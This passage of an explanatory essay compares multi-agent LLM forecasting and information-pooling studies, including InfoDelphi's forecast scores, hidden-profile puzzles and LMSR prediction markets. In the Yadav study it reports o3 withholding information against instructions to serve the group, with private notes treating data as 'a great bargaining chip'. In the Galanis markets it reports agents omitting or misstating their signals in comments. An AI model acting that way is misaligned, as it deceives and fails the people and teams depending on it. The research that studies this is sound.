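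| Rival | Polymarket, rival as it was | Polymarket, rival corrected | FutureX, rival as it was | FutureX, rival corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | −0.049 (−0.076 to −0.022) | −0.016 (−0.030 to −0.003) | −0.061 (−0.096 to −0.026) | −0.015 (−0.033 to +0.003) |
| Three agents debating, all documents | −0.024 (−0.042 to −0.006) | −0.008 (−0.015 to +0.0003) | −0.043 (−0.076 to −0.011) | −0.006 (−0.022 to +0.011) |
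| AIA Forecaster's design | −0.032 (−0.057 to −0.008) | −0.008 (−0.019 to +0.004) | −0.076 (−0.110 to −0.041) | −0.022 (−0.039 to −0.004) |

InfoDelphi beat all nine rivals on both sets of questions by statistically significant margins. Once the rivals got the same correction, most of its lead disappeared. It still had the best score on both sets, but its lead over the debating agents was no longer significant on either.

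Accuracy was also low overall. Answering 23% to every Polymarket question, the share of questions that resolved yes, would have scored 0.178. None of the nine rivals beat that score before the correction, and InfoDelphi scored 0.158. The rivals did not include the market's own price, so the experiment doesn't show whether three agents exchanging documents would have beaten Polymarket's traders.

Li, Tao and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time on the Polymarket questions. Before the final correction, the full system scored 0.165. Distributing the documents at random raised this to 0.167, exchanging only probabilities raised it to 0.169, and skipping the second round raised it to 0.170. None of these increases was statistically significant. Giving every agent all the documents raised the score to 0.182, a statistically significant increase.

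But the agents who got all the documents also saw each other's probabilities. When Li, Tao and colleagues gave everyone all the documents and let them exchange only rationales, the score went back to 0.165. On the Polymarket questions, hiding the probabilities worked as well as splitting the documents. On FutureX, agents with split documents did better, scoring 0.221 against 0.243 for agents who read everything and exchanged only rationales.

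Agents who read the same documents and saw each other's forecasts converged quickly. After one exchange, their forecasts differed by only about a quarter as much as before, so averaging could no longer cancel their errors. Human forecasters on Estimize had the same problem.

Exchanging evidence contributed less to InfoDelphi's score than the design suggests. Three agents who read partly different documents and never communicated scored 0.170, better than the debating agents' 0.182 (lower is better). Letting them exchange rationales and documents improved the score by 0.005, which could be chance. Most of the gain on the Polymarket questions came from averaging opinions that the agents had formed separately, as a poll of strangers also does.

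### Facts that only work together

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 65 puzzles modelled on the hidden profiles that human groups find so hard. The decisive facts in these puzzles are known, whereas with real news stories nobody can be sure that any document holds one.

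In one task, four agents decide where to send people fleeing a disaster. They all know that West City has well-stocked hotels and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
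- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A huge fire is blocking the truck.

Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway up North Hill. Each fact means little without its partner, much as seeing one of two coins doesn't show whether they match.

Single agents that had all the facts got 80.7% of the tasks right, while groups that had to pool the facts through discussion got 30.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with groups getting 67% and single agents 98%. Li, Naito and Shirado also gave three of the tasks to people. Discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people who had all the facts from the start got 60.4%. On the same three tasks, discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 1% to 23%, compared with 73% when it had all the facts.

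The agents could reason well enough with the facts once someone mentioned them. When every agent had to put all its facts in its opening message, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 4% to 93% on a sample of 18 tasks. Instructions to share were less effective than this requirement. On the original three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised accuracy from 23% to 47%, and telling them only that their information might differ raised it to 37%.

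A short procedure worked much better. For two rounds, each agent had to state one or two relevant facts and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summed up the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 went from 4% to 80% on the 18 tasks, and two Gemini models improved to over 70%. Nobody told the agents that their information differed. Still, *Consilience* (2026), which studies the same kind of task, describes existing methods as only partial solutions.

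Discussion helped larger groups less. It improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, but the tests of groups of five or more used only five tasks for each size.

### Withholding with nothing to gain

The agents in these puzzles may not have realized that a fact was worth mentioning. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) ruled out that explanation in their experiment. They divided 100 pieces of information among ten copies of a model and gave each copy tasks that needed pieces the others held. A public list showed which agent held each piece. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. The instructions told every agent to maximize the group's total revenue.

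Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as perfectly cooperative agents would have. OpenAI's o3-mini completed 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%. To find out whether o3 was unable or unwilling to do better, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange. o3 reached 95% when software answered every request, but only 15% when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them.

About 39% of o3's private notes included plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, and one described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes. Successors to these 2025 models may behave differently, but the results show that removing the prize doesn't guarantee that a model will share information.

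When Yadav and colleagues paid agents $1,000 for every piece of information they shared, a small sum next to the $10,000 an agent earned for completing a task, o3 completed nearly three times as many tasks. Explicitly telling the agents to ask for what they needed, send what others asked for, and submit at once increased o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5 mini's.

### Traders with a comment box

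Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, had models trade for profit, which gave them a reason to withhold information. Three agents took turns trading in an LMSR market with b = 100. Three yes-or-no signals determined the contract's payout, and each agent was given the payout rule but only some of the signals. In about half of the markets, agents could also post public comments.

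All the contracts were separable, so rational traders should reach the right price by trading alone. The first 1,772 markets used eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The median market reached the right price when the reasoning was simple. When the contract paid only if all three signals were yes, and all three were, the median price was about 73 cents instead of a dollar. In the hardest version, it was 50 cents.

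In that version, the contract pays if exactly two signals are yes, and each trader sees only the other two traders' signals. All three are in fact yes, so the contract is worthless. The first trader sees two yeses but doesn't know her own signal, so she sets the price at 50 cents. Everyone can infer from this that the second and third signals aren't both no. The second trader also sees two yeses and leaves the price at 50. If the third trader's signal were no, the second would have known that his own must be yes, and he would have bought until the price reached a dollar. The third trader can therefore work out that her signal is yes and sell until the price is 0.

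Few markets got that far. In April 2026 Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better than the earlier ones on the easier contracts, but in the hardest version only 17% of their markets ended within ten cents of the right price, about the same as the earlier models' 19%. The newer models were less often confidently wrong, and two thirds of their markets ended near 50 cents.

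The first trader could have solved the hardest version with one honest comment posting the two signals it saw, because the other two traders would then have known all three. Yet comments made no detectable difference to accuracy in the first wave. That estimate averages over all four contracts, including two that the median market priced correctly without help, so it could hide a benefit in the harder ones. Galanis also found that agents often omitted or misstated their signals in comments, especially when the contract was complicated.

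The agents' secrecy wasn't well planned. A trader who has made her last trade loses nothing by revealing her signal, but the first and second traders were at most slightly more open after their last trades than before. Agents were also more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, when a market could end, even if they knew that theirs would run for nine rounds.

Copies of one model also bring fewer independent opinions to a market than there are copies. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, traded in an LMSR market. All ten were right together or wrong together more often than if their errors had been independent.

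### From copies of a model to competing people

The procedures that helped the models are easy to try on people. A team could divide the reading, have everyone forecast before seeing anyone else's forecast, and ask each member for a fact and a reason why the favourite might be wrong. Estimize's experiment supports hiding other people's forecasts, and hidden profiles cause similar problems for people and models. Dividing the reading would also save work, since each InfoDelphi agent read only about two thirds of the documents.

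People's disagreements may be harder to settle than those between copies of a model, which have the same training and so come close to having a common prior. The specialists and superforecasters who argued for months about human extinction may not have had one.

InfoDelphi also avoids the problem of persuading anyone to disclose evidence. Its instructions warn agents that the others will ignore any claim without a citation, which resembles the supervisor's promise in *Tell Me Why*. Its software then passes on every document an agent cites. A human competitor could cite her weakest document and trade on her best one. She could also decide not to look for documents at all, whereas the agents were given theirs.

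The electrician would need a much larger bonus to share than o3 did. Withholding earned o3 nothing, so any bonus made sharing the better choice. In the winner-takes-all ferry contest, telling a rival about the inspection cost the electrician $20 on average, so a $2 bonus would not have changed her mind.
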